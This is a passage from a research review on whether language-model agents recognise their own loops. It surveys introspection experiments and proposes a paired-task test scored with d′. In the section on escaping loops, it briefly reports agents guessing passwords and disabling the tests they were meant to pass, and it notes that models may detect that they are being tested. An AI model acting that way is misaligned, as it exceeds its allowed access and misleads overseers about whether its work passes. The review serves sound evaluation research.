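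Going off topic also differs from looping because off-topic text clashes with the question, while each round of a loop may fit it. The researchers also used a mild repetition penalty to suppress loops, because strong steering tends to make models repeat themselves. When they varied the steering strength, restarts were most common slightly below the usual level. At higher strengths, the answers broke down into repetition and the models recovered less often. The models may have failed to detect the repetition, or steering may have damaged them too much to write anything sensible.

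### Reporting an injected concept

Jack Lindsey designed the experiments in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* to rule out the possibility that the model is reading its own output, which explains restarts well. He told Claude models that he could inject "thoughts" into their neural networks and would do so on half of the trials. He then asked whether the model detected an injected thought and, if so, what it was about. On injection trials he steered the model towards one of 50 words, such as *dust* or *poetry*, from just before the question until the end of the answer.

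Steering a model towards a concept tends to make it talk about that concept. If researchers steer a model towards "love" and ask what it is thinking about, it may begin "I am thinking about" and then produce "love" because steering has made that word the most probable, without representing anything about its own state. The yes-or-no question is harder to answer this way, because steering a model towards "dust" does not in itself steer it towards "yes". A response also counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before it mentioned the word.

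The best models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, succeeded in about 20% of trials when Lindsey used the best injection strength and injected the concept about two-thirds of the way through the network's layers. The publicly released models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, though a model with a true false-alarm rate of 3% would also give none in about one in 20 such tests. The same injections did not make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions to which it normally answered "no". Random directions worked less well than concepts, and the model reported them in only 9 of 100 trials even at a much greater strength.

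Some failures resembled the restarts that McKenzie and colleagues studied. After an injection of "amphitheaters", Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything and began to describe its mental state as typical, but wrote "my typical amphitheaters wait, that's odd". It then reported the injection correctly. This did not count as a success because the model could have noticed the word by reading its own output.

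The two studies also differ in which concepts models notice. Opus 4.1 did best on abstract nouns such as *justice* and *betrayal*. McKenzie and colleagues left out the more abstract features because models struggled to recognise steering towards them as abnormal. That difficulty makes sense if models in their study were mostly reacting to what they had written, because a sentence about Hawaiian tourism stands out more in an answer about fractions than a change in tone does.

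### Disowning one's own words

In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" as Opus 4.1's answer, although it didn't fit the conversation. When asked about the word in the next turn, the model normally said it was an accident. But if Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the model's hidden states before that answer, the model tended to accept the word as intended.

The conversation was the same in both cases, so the model's judgement depended on its earlier hidden states as well as the text. Because the model had to judge its own past behaviour, this task is closer to recognising a loop than detecting a stray concept is. An agent that could tell which actions it had planned might understand better than an outside reader why it kept repeating one. However, the model only had to answer a question about a single word, and did not have to detect a pattern or change what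 it was doing.

The prompt matters a great deal in concept injection too. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", without explaining the setup, injection raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 answers showed any sign of awareness of the injected concept. Few models in real loops are told what to look for, so the 20% success rate with an explanation is weak evidence of how often a model would notice a problem unprompted.

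### Altered or merely unusual?

Singh and colleagues object to the main injection experiment because the statements "my activations were altered" and "my current state is unusual" are both true on every injection trial and both false on every control trial. A model that detects only unusual states will therefore answer as accurately as one that detects the alteration.

To separate the two, they added a third condition in which they left the hidden states alone and made the *prompt* strange. It told the model, at length, that it was obsessed with a concept such as sushi and that everything it said had to relate to it. The researchers then asked the usual question about injected thoughts. For three of the models they tested, the share of trials on which the model reported an injection was:

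| Model | Nothing altered | Concept injected | Strange prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0% | 10.9% | 48.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.6% | 35.8% | 32.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 0% | 3.8% |

Gemma-3-27B reported an injection more than four times as often when only the prompt was strange as when there really was an injection. Llama-3.1-8B hardly distinguished between the two. Qwen2.5-72B almost never reported an injection, so we can conclude little from its results. The two models that detected real injections best, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, also frequently reported an injection when only the prompt was strange.

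The question gave the models no way to say that the prompt was the cause. Someone who has just read that they are obsessed with sushi might reasonably answer "yes" when asked whether somebody put a thought into their mind. Singh and colleagues therefore ran a version with three possible answers. For Llama-3.1-70B, with one of two wordings, the results were:

| What the researchers did | Model answered "nothing" | Model answered "injection" | Model answered "prompt" |
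|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a concept | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Used a strange prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

When there was an injection, the model usually reported that something had happened, but it attributed this to the prompt almost as often as to the injection. With the other wording, it performed near chance. This supports the view that the model detected something unusual but could not identify what kind of change had caused it.

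In the trials in the last row, the model answered that nothing had been done 55% of the time, even though the strange prompt was in plain view and consisted of sentences such as "You are obsessed with sushi". Its failure to separate the two causes may therefore reflect difficulty with the task in general as much as a lack of access to its hidden states. Singh and colleagues conclude that success in the original test is not good evidence of introspection, but they do not conclude that models lack it.

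For loops, whether a loop produces an unusual state matters more than what causes that state. A model that detected a problem in the middle of a loop could reread its steps to identify it, without knowing whether the problem came from its hidden states or its prompt. But it isn't clear that a model would detect a problem while looping. Duan and colleagues found that a model becomes almost certain of its next token once it is looping, so a detector that responds to confusion or conflict might miss the loop. Probes can distinguish looping from normal reasoning, so the hidden states do differ, but none of the injection experiments tested whether the mechanism behind these reports responds to that difference.

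### Labels that can be read from the input

Singh and colleagues also re-examined two tests that don't use injections. In the first, Li Ji-An and colleagues used a model's hidden states to compute a label for each of many sentences. They showed the model some sentences with their labels and asked it to predict the labels of other sentences. Success seemed to require the model to have some information about its own activations.

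The sentences described actions such as telling a baby that one loved or hated her, and some of the labels came from a probe that separated ethical violations from harmless acts. A model could therefore do well by judging the ethics of each sentence. When the researchers trained the probe on randomly shuffled ethical labels, it still gave every sentence a well-defined label based on the hidden states, but the labels no longer matched anything obvious in the text. The model's accuracy fell almost to the level achieved by always choosing the more common label. For another set of labels, simple classifiers given only the input words did at least as well as the model.

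The second test used prompts that contradicted what a model had learned, for example by giving Rome as the capital of France. Models predicted a measure of how strongly each belief was represented in their own hidden states. Singh and colleagues gave a classifier only the two names involved, such as "France" and "Rome", and not the assertion linking them. Its accuracy was 50–57%, compared with 42–54% for the models. Guessing among the three possible labels would give about 33%.

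Both results concern privileged access, because the information the models were supposed to find inside themselves was largely available from outside. The same is usually true of information about loops.

### Why so many apples?

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the injection experiment on two much larger open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in 3.6–53.9% of its coherent answers but named the right concept in only 1.3–13.9%. Llama reported an injection in 4.3–31.7% and named the right concept in 0.7–12.9%. Neither model gave a false alarm, though there were only 30 control trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

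When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21.3%. The wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words, whatever the researchers had injected. If the models had a partial view of their hidden states, their mistakes should have been related to the injected concept. They might, for example, have said "river" for "ocean".

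Lederman and Mahowald argue that the models detect *that* something has happened by one process and work out *what* by another. Several results support this:

- Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into Qwen's answers, but correct ones took about 15 to 43 words on average, depending on the layer. The decision about whether there was an injection often came with the first token.
- When the researchers stopped steering before Qwen began its answer, it detected injections about as often but mentioned the right concept much less at the later layers.
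- When they made the concept word appear earlier in the conversation, correct naming improved more than detection did.

The correct names may therefore come from the steering itself, which gradually pushes the model towards the injected word as it writes. As with Maier's participants, the model's explanation of a real change was often a plausible guess.

Further controls limit even the evidence for detection. At many layers, Qwen answered "yes" as often when asked whether another model had received an injection as when asked about itself. Its answers there probably reflect a tendency to say "yes" to this kind of question. At the better layers, it answered "yes" more often about itself, but it still often made odd claims. At one setting, the steered model reported in 29% of coherent answers that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts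 into a cow.

A model that sensed only that something was wrong would not be recognising a loop. It would still have to find the cause, and it might settle for the first plausible explanation, as Qwen did with "apple".

### How the answer "no" gives way

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced how Gemma-3-27B produces its reports. They describe a two-stage process in which an injection first activates features in the layers just after it, which they call "evidence carriers". These then suppress "gate" features in later layers that promote the answer "no" by default, so "yes" becomes more likely. Different concepts activate different evidence carriers, but these carriers act on a common set of gates. Naming the concept relies largely on separate mechanisms in later layers, which agrees with what Lederman and Mahowald found from behaviour alone.

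Macar and colleagues steered the model from one concept towards another, and then in reverse. Both directions triggered detection in 23.3% of pairs of concepts that the model usually detected, and in 3.2% of pairs that it usually missed. If a single direction were responsible for detection, moving the hidden states one way along it could trigger detection, but moving them the opposite way could not. Detection is therefore more complicated than a tendency of some concepts to push the model towards "yes".

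The mechanism doesn't settle the objection by Singh and colleagues. A gate that opens when enough evidence arrives could be an elaborate version of the threshold rule they imagined, and the gates might only control how the model answers this kind of question.

The experiments do show which stage of training produces the ability. A version of Gemma that had completed only its initial training on text reported injections about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. Another model, OLMo-3.1-32B, has published versions from each stage of training. After fine-tuning on example answers, it still gave many false alarms. It began to distinguish injections from control trials only after a stage that used pairs of answers to make the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. When Macar and colleagues repeated this stage but shuffled which answer in each pair was better, the ability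 almost disappeared.

No single subject in the answer pairs was necessary for detecting injections, so the model apparently did not learn to detect them from examples of detection. This matters for the strictest reading of "without added code", which excludes training on the ability in question. A general kind of training can produce a limited ability to monitor internal states as a side effect. It is unknown whether it can also produce an ability to recognise loops this way. DeLoop used similar comparisons, but it directly taught agents to avoid repeated actions.

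### Detection that does not reach the answer

A model may also detect more than it reports. Developers train models to refuse some requests, and many models learn to deny having thoughts or inner states. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction associated with refusal from Gemma's hidden states, the share of injections the model reported rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. The share of injected concepts it both detected and correctly named rose from 4.6% to 24.1%.

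In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. The model normally denied that a concept had been injected into its earlier context. But the answers its intermediate layers favoured showed clear signs of detection, which weakened in the final layers. After the model received a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. In the larger models studied by Lederman and Mahowald, the middle layers also favoured "yes" far more than usual on many trials where the model eventually answered "no".

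A model's denial that anything is wrong is therefore weak evidence that it has detected nothing. The same could be true when a model denies that it is going in circles. But a signal that does not affect the model's answer may not affect its choice of action either.

### Finding the altered token

*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a task that requires a model to locate a change in its internal states, rather than only sense that something is unusual. Each prompt contains ten labelled tokens. The researchers inject a concept at one of them or at none, and the model must name the altered position or answer "none". The text is the same either way, and the model cannot use its own output as a clue because only the first token of its answer counts.

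A model that guessed among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time. The table gives averages over six ways of labelling the positions:

| Model | Correct position when a token was altered | Correct "none" when nothing was altered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.5% | 89.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.3% | 62.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66.0% | 87.8% |

Injecting random directions of the same size did not work, and accuracy was also low when the researchers put the concept word in the text instead of injecting the concept. However, they used only the 300 concepts that each model had located best in earlier trials, so the figures overstate how well the models would do with an arbitrary concept. The results also depended on the labels. When these were digits in random order, Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered "none" in only 13% of the unaltered trials.

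The researchers then traced the answers to *attention heads*, the parts of a model that carry information from one token to another. A group of 32 "gate heads", about 3–4% of the total, influenced whether the model reported a change. One or two "router heads" in a later layer helped select which position it named. When Zou and colleagues made the router heads attend to an unaltered position, the models most often named that position. A report can therefore depend on an internal mechanism and still be wrong if something has disturbed that mechanism.

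These results partly answer Singh and colleagues, because the models must have had information about where the disturbance was, which a general sense of strangeness would not provide. But a detector that checked each token for anything unusual would also provide that information. Zou and colleagues count the detection of an internal change as introspective access, as long as the report depends on the change and isn't a direct translation of it into words, so they do not see such a detector as a rival explanation. The control with concept words is also weaker than a strange prompt would be, because a common noun in a list of tokens is not very strange.

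Locating one altered token is still a long way from noticing a loop, where no single token need be abnormal.

### Predicting one's own answers

Monitoring might also show in how well a model can predict itself. An agent about to try a fifth approach would benefit from knowing that it is likely to end up where the previous four did. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, created a set of tests called Introspect-Bench for abilities of roughly this kind. It has four tasks, which the models must mostly do without writing out any reasoning:

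- predict a particular word, from the first to the tenth, of the answer they would give to a prompt
- predict which side of an ethical dilemma they would choose after reasoning about it
- work out which of five similar questions produced one of their own answers
- write clues to a secret word from which another copy of the same model can guess it

Models generally predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). On the ethical dilemmas, GPT-5.2's forecasts of what it would choose after reasoning were much closer to its eventual choices than its immediate answers were. The model apparently had some information about what it would conclude before it started reasoning.

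The researchers looked for the source of this effect in an open model, Qwen3-32B. One layer spread its attention more widely over the prompt when the model was forecasting its choice than when the model simply answered. Copying the wider attention pattern into an ordinary answer reproduced 23.9% of the difference between the two responses. Most of the effect therefore has other causes, and the forecasting instruction may work partly by making the model consider the dilemma more carefully.

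Better self-prediction suggests privileged access, but the process behind it may not be second-order. Singh and colleagues point out, about earlier work of this type, that a model can predict itself by doing the task internally and reading off the result. A calculator could "predict" its answer to a sum in the same way. Such a rehearsal would still help an agent in a loop if it showed that the next attempt would fail, but it might just as easily reproduce the mistake. None of the tasks in Introspect-Bench involves repeated failure.

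### Do the report and the behaviour share a cause?

When a model writes "I keep going round in circles" and then changes course, the same internal process might produce both the sentence and the change, or the sentence might be a separate habit of speech. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) developed a way to look for such a shared cause, though they applied it to learned preferences rather than loops.

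Researchers trained Qwen3-32B to make choices on behalf of 100 fictional characters, such as choosing washing machines for Kafka's Gregor Samsa. Each character had random weights for five qualities, such as noise and price. The training data showed only which option each character preferred, not the weights. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked the model how heavily it weighed each quality, then compared its answers with the weights implied by its choices.

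Partway through training, a model's behaviour can follow a rule that the model cannot state. After 1,000 steps, the model's choices closely followed the intended weights, with a correlation of 0.82, but the correlation between its choices and its reports was only about 0.25. After 3,000 steps, the first correlation had risen to 0.92 and the second to 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything.

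The researchers used these two stages to build 32 pairs of models. In each pair, both models made good choices for the same new character, but only one reported its weights accurately. The researchers estimated how much each trained component contributed to choosing and to reporting, then compared the two patterns. Similarity averaged 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the others, where 1 means the patterns are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

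Atkinson and colleagues tested this by switching on only the components that mattered most for one task and measuring how much of the model's behaviour on the other task returned. In the models that reported accurately, restoring a given share of that behaviour took 8 to 12 times fewer components. This suggests that choosing and reporting used some of the same components.

The method distinguishes between groups better than between individual models, because the similarity scores overlap. A low score is also weak evidence that a report is inaccurate, since some accurate reporters had low scores too. The preferences were also stable and simple, while being stuck is temporary and depends on the last few steps. Researchers could still apply the comparison to loops by testing whether the same components lead a model to write "I'm stuck" and to try something else. If the two sets of components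 overlapped very little, the model might be changing course for other reasons, even if it always wrote "I'm stuck" at the right moment.

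## How to test for loop recognition

Each experiment described so far tests only part of what recognition requires. The Wikipedia races, for example, show agents leaving loops, but they include no comparable games in which returning to the same page is the right move. The test proposed here combines the earlier designs, and a laboratory could run it on an ordinary language-model agent. The scores used to illustrate it are invented.

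In one test, researchers give an agent pairs of tasks that look almost the same. In each pair, the agent's repetition is useless in one task, so it should change course, while similar repetition is productive in the other, so it should carry on. An agent that recognises its loops will change course mostly when the repetition is useless.

### Pairs of tasks

Suppose an agent starts a server, checks its status ten times, and gets "still starting" each time. In the loop version, the agent reads in its instructions that the server normally starts within one check, while in the productive version it reads that this takes about twenty. The agent's actions and their results are identical in both versions, so a detector that compares only those will respond the same way to both.

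*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of pairing to test whether models know when to use a tool. A humidifier helps a very dry room and harms a dangerously wet one, so a model can't answer both questions correctly just by knowing what a humidifier does.

The server task has a weakness, because the agent only needs to conclude that the server is broken, which is a first-order fact about the world. Other pairs should therefore contain loops that the agent causes. Chen and colleagues, who developed DeLoop, describe an agent that was counting clusters of online servers on a grid. It had one tool to find an unvisited server and another to mark a server as visited. Nothing on the grid was broken, but the agent searched three times without marking the server it had found, so it received the same coordinates each time. In a productive version, the agent would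 mark each server before searching again, and the same call would return a new server every time.

The loops should vary in length and wording, and some should consist of different methods that all fail for the same reason. The productive tasks should vary too. When Hou and colleagues scanned agent projects for endless loops, they had to exclude many harmless cycles, including programs that page through results, poll for a change or read a continuous stream of data.

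Faults that clear by themselves are especially useful. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, planted twelve types of fault in programming tasks that agents could otherwise solve. In one, the system that runs the agent's commands fails twice and then recovers, so an agent that gives up at the first error fails the task. In another, the agent can never write to the folder it needs to change, so it wastes its effort if it never gives up.

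The researchers also need to decide in advance when an agent has seen enough to know that it is stuck. For each fault, Chen, Zhao and colleagues wrote a card listing the necessary evidence. For the locked folder, the evidence is a refused edit, followed by either a check of who owns the folder or a refused attempt to change its permissions. In the proposed test, a change of course counts only after this point, or after the matching step in the productive task.

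### Detectors off, neutral instructions

The harness must not contain a loop detector, and it is easy to leave one in by accident. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), the harness inserts a reminder after five identical calls in every condition. That is reasonable in a study of other features, but an agent that left a loop at the sixth call might only be responding to the reminder. The same harness has the model summarise old steps to save space, and a summary could delete the repetitions or point them out. Researchers testing for loop recognition should switch off both functions and record everything the model receives.

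The instructions should state the goal and describe the tools without mentioning loops, repetition or giving up. Both tasks in a pair should have the same step limit.

In a separate set of runs, the researchers tell the agent that it is in a loop. If it still can't get out, the loop is too hard for it, so its failure in the main test doesn't show whether it recognised the loop.

### What each explanation predicts

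An agent could leave a loop for at least four reasons. It may leave by *chance*, with the same probability on every pass. It may follow a *script* it learned in training, such as "change course after three identical calls". It may *read the transcript* of its steps and infer that they are leading nowhere. Or it may have *access to internal states* that give it information an outside reader couldn't get from the transcript. The last two can both count as recognition.

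| Condition | Chance | Script | Reading the transcript | Access to internal states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectors off, neutral instructions | Leaves at a constant rate per pass | Leaves after a fixed number of repeats | Leaves more often as failures add up | The same, possibly before the text shows a loop |
| New, longer or reworded loops | Same rate as in other loops | Leaves only loops that fit the rule | Leaves most loops that a careful reader would spot | Leaves them if the internal signal is general |
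| Productive repetition | Changes course as often as in loops | Changes course whenever the rule applies | Seldom changes course | Seldom changes course |
| History hidden | No effect | Fails if the rule needs the history | Can't tell loops from productive repetition | The same, since a standard model computes its hidden states from the text |
| Transcript labelled as another agent's | No effect | No effect unless the rule depends on the label | Spots the loop about equally well | Does better on its own transcript |
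| Costly stop button | Presses it equally often in both tasks | Presses it after a fixed number of repeats, whatever the cost | Presses it mainly in loops, and later if it costs more | The same |
| Suspected internal features removed | No effect | Weaker if these features carry out the rule | Weaker for its own and other agents' loops | Weaker mainly for its own loops |

Productive repetition best distinguishes recognition from chance and from simple scripts. Reading and internal access predict similar results in most rows, so a laboratory could find good evidence of recognition and still not know which of the two explains it.

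### Escaping by chance

If an agent leaves a loop with probability *q* on each pass, it stays with probability 1 − *q*. The probability that it stays for *k* passes in a row is (1 − *q*)<sup>*k*</sup>, so the probability that it has left by then is 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*k*</sup>. With *q* = 0.1, the results are:

| Passes | Agents that have left by chance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
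| 20 | 88% |

An agent that cannot recognise loops can therefore escape 65% of them within ten passes. The researchers should record when each escape happens, because if escapes are due to chance, the same share of the remaining runs will end on each pass.

Pooling results from different tasks can make an agent seem to become more stuck over time, even if its chance of leaving the loop never changes in any task. Suppose the agent has a 30% chance of leaving on each pass in half the tasks and a 2% chance in the other half. Overall, 16% of runs will end on the first pass, but only about 6% of the remaining runs will end on the sixth, because most of those runs are from the harder tasks. Running each task many times from the same saved starting point and analysing the tasks separately avoids this problem.

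Each copy of a sentence may also directly make the next copy more probable. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) reports a similar effect from a history of failure. Xiao and Yu gave search agents questions about fictional people and organisations, along with one of two histories of about the same length. Each contained ten earlier searches, which either followed a dead end or were irrelevant. Qwen3-Next found the productive line of search in 87% of runs after irrelevant searches but only 23.5% after a dead end. Seven of the eight other models tested also switched less often after a dead end, by 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points.

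This is the opposite of what we would expect if the models recognised their loops, although the dead-end searches may also have supplied names that prompted further searches. Without the irrelevant history, the researchers could not have ruled out that a long context alone made the models less flexible.

### Measuring discrimination

Researchers need to combine two rates. The *hit rate*, H, is the share of loops in which the agent changes course, and the *false-alarm rate*, F, is the share of productive tasks in which it does. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which discusses tests of how well people check AI-assisted work, points out that a test that scores only hits rewards suspicion. An agent that abandoned everything after two attempts would get a perfect score on such a test.

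Signal detection theory treats the agent as if it weighed the evidence that it is stuck and changed course once the evidence passed a threshold. The evidence varies from task to task, but if the agent can tell loops from productive repetition, it will be stronger on average in loops. The measure *d′* ("d-prime") is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. For example, z(0.8) is 0.84 because 80% of the curve lies below a point 0.84 standard deviations above its middle. Two agents that both change course in 80 of 100 loops can have very different scores:

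| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Changed course in loops | 80 of 100 (71–87%) | 80 of 100 (71–87%) |
| Changed course in productive tasks | 60 of 100 (50–69%) | 10 of 100 (6–17%) |
| z(H) − z(F) | 0.84 − 0.25 | 0.84 − (−1.28) |
| d′ | 0.59 (0.21 to 0.96) | 2.12 (1.69 to 2.56) |

The ranges in brackets are approximate 95% confidence intervals. Agent A tells the two kinds of task apart slightly better than chance, but mostly it just changes course a lot. Agent B tells them apart much better. An agent that leaves at random does so at the same rate in both, so its d′ is zero for any *q*.

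A second measure, the *criterion*, describes how readily the agent changes course. It is −½[z(H) + z(F)], and a negative value means that the agent is quick to change course. The criterion is −0.55 for agent A and 0.22 for agent B. Agents can differ in this way and still have similar accuracy. Dong and colleagues found two models with accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64 on a test of when to use a tool. One rarely used the tool even when it should have, and the other used it most of the time.

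If either rate is 0% or 100%, d′ becomes infinite. The usual remedy is to add half to each count and one to each total before calculating the rates. A perfect score on 100 loops and 100 productive tasks then gives a d′ of 5.16, while a perfect score on five of each gives 2.77.

The intervals in the table assume that every run is independent. If the 100 runs of each type came from only 20 tasks, and all runs of the same task ended the same way, agent A's interval would widen to between −0.25 and 1.43, and its result could easily be due to chance. A safer method is the *bootstrap*, which recalculates d′ many times from random resamples of the data. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) used 1,000 resamples to measure how well people could tell AI from human partners. For loops, researchers should resample whole tasks, as Chen,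 Zhao and colleagues did, so that repeated runs of one task stay together.

### Hiding the history

The harness can show the agent all its earlier steps, only the latest few or none. If the agent recognises loops by reading its earlier steps, its d′ should depend on how much of the loop it can see. A loop of five steps takes ten steps to appear twice, so an agent that sees only the last eight should find it harder to recognise than a loop of two steps. *TIDE* varied the number of visible steps to measure how memory affects success, and the same method would work for loops.

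When the researchers hide the history, they should replace it with irrelevant text of the same length. They should also check that the current screen doesn't reveal the past, for example through a clock or a message such as "sixth attempt". If the agent can still tell loops from productive repetition, it is using some other clue in the task.

### The same transcript from another agent

A model may respond differently to the same mistake depending on who seems to have made it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed identical errors either in a model's own answer or in the user's message. It defines the *blind spot* as the relative drop in a model's success rate when the error appears to be its own. A model that corrected 80% of the user's errors and 28% of its own would have a blind spot of 65%. The average for 14 models without reasoning training was 64.5%, so these models often failed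 to use knowledge they had.

An error in the user's message also gives the model a new turn in which to respond, and Tsui could not separate this from the effect of authorship. Xiao and Yu kept the format the same and varied only whether they told the agent that it had done the earlier searches itself or that a previous assistant had. None of the ten models showed a detectable difference in how often it switched strategy. But most of the models switched in more than 80% of runs even after the dead-end history, which may have left little room for a difference.

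To test for loop recognition, researchers would give an agent its own transcript, with and without a note that another agent produced it, and ask for the next action in each case. They would also give the transcript to a different model of similar ability.

The second model is necessary because a standard model computes essentially the same hidden states whether it wrote a text or received it in the same format. Telling the model who wrote the text changes its input, so this can change its behaviour without any self-monitoring. Better evidence of privileged access would be a crossover, in which each of two models detects its own loops earlier than the other model does. Even then, each might just be more familiar with its own style of writing.

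### A costly way out

The researchers next add a button that stops the task or asks for help, but the agent loses some points by pressing it. As in the opt-out tests with animals, the agent can act on its lack of progress without having to find a solution.

Such an option can have a large effect. When an obstacle required outside help, the eight models tested by Chen, Zhao and colleagues gathered enough evidence to know this in 98.6% of runs. They then made another 38.9 tool calls on average, and 34% of runs reached the limit of 80 steps. When the models had a tool for asking for help, the average fell to 17.5 and only 6.7% of runs reached the limit. However, the tool's instructions, which were to use it for lasting problems that the agent could not fix, may have caused part of the improvement. In the proposed test, the instructions would describe only what the button does and what the agent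 gives up by pressing it.

Pressing the button during productive repetition is a false alarm. In ten runs, agents asked for help with a fault that had cleared after two failed calls, and they handed over no work.

Varying the penalty for unnecessary stops makes the test more informative. If loops and productive tasks are equally common, and an unnecessary stop is penalised three times as heavily as a missed loop, the agent should stop only when what it has seen is at least three times as likely in a loop as in a productive task. With a higher penalty, it should wait for stronger evidence, but its d′, which measures how well it distinguishes loops from productive tasks, should stay roughly the same. An agent with a rule to stop after five repeats would behave the same way whatever the penalty.

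### Removing internal features

If the laboratory can change the model's hidden states, it can look for features that differ between the loops and their productive twins. This comparison avoids a weakness of the earlier probes, which may respond to any repetition. Lazaridis and colleagues used a related method to find layers where removing a component strongly changes the probability that a loop continues. But a component can sustain a loop by copying text, without monitoring anything.

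The researchers would remove the suspected features and, as in the steering experiments, compare the result with removing random features of similar activity. They should then measure d′ on the agent's own loops, the criterion, success at ordinary tasks, and the ability to spot loops in another agent's transcript. If only the criterion changes, the features affect the agent's willingness to change course rather than its ability to detect loops. Dong and colleagues found a similar pattern when they steered copies of models towards acting and trained the original models to imitate them. The trained models became readier to act, with no significant change in sensitivity.

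The best evidence for a mechanism specific to self-monitoring would be a drop in d′ on the agent's own loops while its other abilities stayed the same. If the agent also became worse at spotting other agents' loops, the features would probably be used for reading in general. That result would still be consistent with recognition.

### Does the escape fit the cause?

An agent may leave a loop by doing something irrelevant. On the grid of servers, the right response is to mark the server that the search returned. Searching again with different wording or guessing the final count would end the exact repetition without solving the problem. If the agent chose at random among five actions and only one addressed the cause, its first change of course would be right 20% of the time. If it also had a 65% chance of leaving the loop within ten passes, it would leave in that time with the right action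 in 13% of runs.

Graders need a clear rule for what counts as a real change. *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (2026) tells them to judge the underlying strategy, so a new source of evidence or method of diagnosis counts, but slightly changing a command or using another tool for the same purpose does not. The researchers should apply this rule to both loops and productive tasks when they calculate d′, then score separately how well each escape fits the cause of the loop.

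Some ways of escaping a loop are worse than staying in it. Agents in *Knowing When to Stop* sometimes guessed passwords or disabled the tests they were supposed to pass. Gemini 3.5 Flash tried such actions in 18% of runs with a lasting obstacle when it had no tool for asking for help. An agent that does this may well have recognised that its earlier approach was failing, but it should not get credit for an appropriate escape.

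### Scoring words and actions separately

A test should give a separate score to what an agent says about a loop. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models tried to identify a teenager's writing and later explained their errors. DeepSeek V4 gave the most self-critical explanations, often admitting that it had relied on stereotypes. It was also the least accurate and most confident model when the six judged the writing without knowing who had written it.

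The researchers can calculate d′ for the agent's statements as they do for its actions, by counting how often it says it is stuck during loops and how often it says so during productive tasks. They should also ask some copies of the agent "Are you stuck?" and others "Are you making progress?", because a model that tends to answer "yes" would otherwise seem more self-aware than it is.

To count as evidence of loop recognition, a statement should describe the agent's own behaviour, such as "I have searched three times without marking the server". "The server isn't responding" describes only the obstacle. A language model graded the requests for help in *Knowing When to Stop* and rated 99.7% as fully describing the obstacle, but 35.7% as giving an incomplete account of the agent's own progress.

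To test whether writing "I'm going in circles" helps an agent change course, researchers can delete the sentence from the context just before the next action and let the agent continue. If the agent changes course as often as it does with the sentence left in, it probably didn't need the sentence.

### Ways the test could mislead

Published tasks tend to end up in training data. A program can generate new ones with invented names, as Xiao and Yu did for 1,000 small collections of documents. The laboratory can also keep some types of loop unpublished. If an agent does much better on the published types than on the unpublished ones, it may have learned the published types. New tasks also address Block's objection about a machine with a stored response to every situation, as long as a simple rule can't solve them.

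Models may notice they are being tested, since ten identical failures in a row can look staged. Claude Fable 5 was left out of the dead-end part of Xiao and Yu's study because its safety layer blocked invented tool histories. Xiao and Yu also tried using rigged search results to let agents get into dead ends on their own, but many runs ended before the agent reached an ordinary search that would show whether it switched. Pairing tasks helps because suspicion should affect both tasks in a pair. If suspicion makes the agent more willing to change course, hits and false alarms will both increase.

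Fluent comments can sway graders, whether people or models. McKenzie and colleagues tried a judge that also gave credit for gradual returns to the topic. It gave the answers it rated highest an average of 8.2, while people who graded the same answers blind gave 3.3, so the researchers did not use it for their results. In a loop test, the graders who score actions should see the transcript with the agent's comments, the model's name and the condition removed. A second group can score the comments.

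A test also can't separate good monitoring from bad if agents leave every loop immediately or, as in the hard games of LLM-WikiRace, almost never recover. A pilot study could select loops that agents leave in 20–80% of runs and can nearly always leave when told about them. The pilot should use several agents, because loops chosen to be difficult for one would give the others an unfair advantage.

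### Results that would count against recognition

The researchers should publish their criteria before running the test, so that they can't explain away an unwelcome result afterwards. Each of these results would count against recognition:

- The agent changes course about as often during productive repetition as in loops.
- It leaves exact loops but not reworded ones, even though it can leave both when told about them.
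- It distinguishes loops from productive repetition equally well when it can't see its history.
- Its escapes fit the cause no more often than random choices would.
- It says accurately that it is stuck, but this makes no difference to what it does next.

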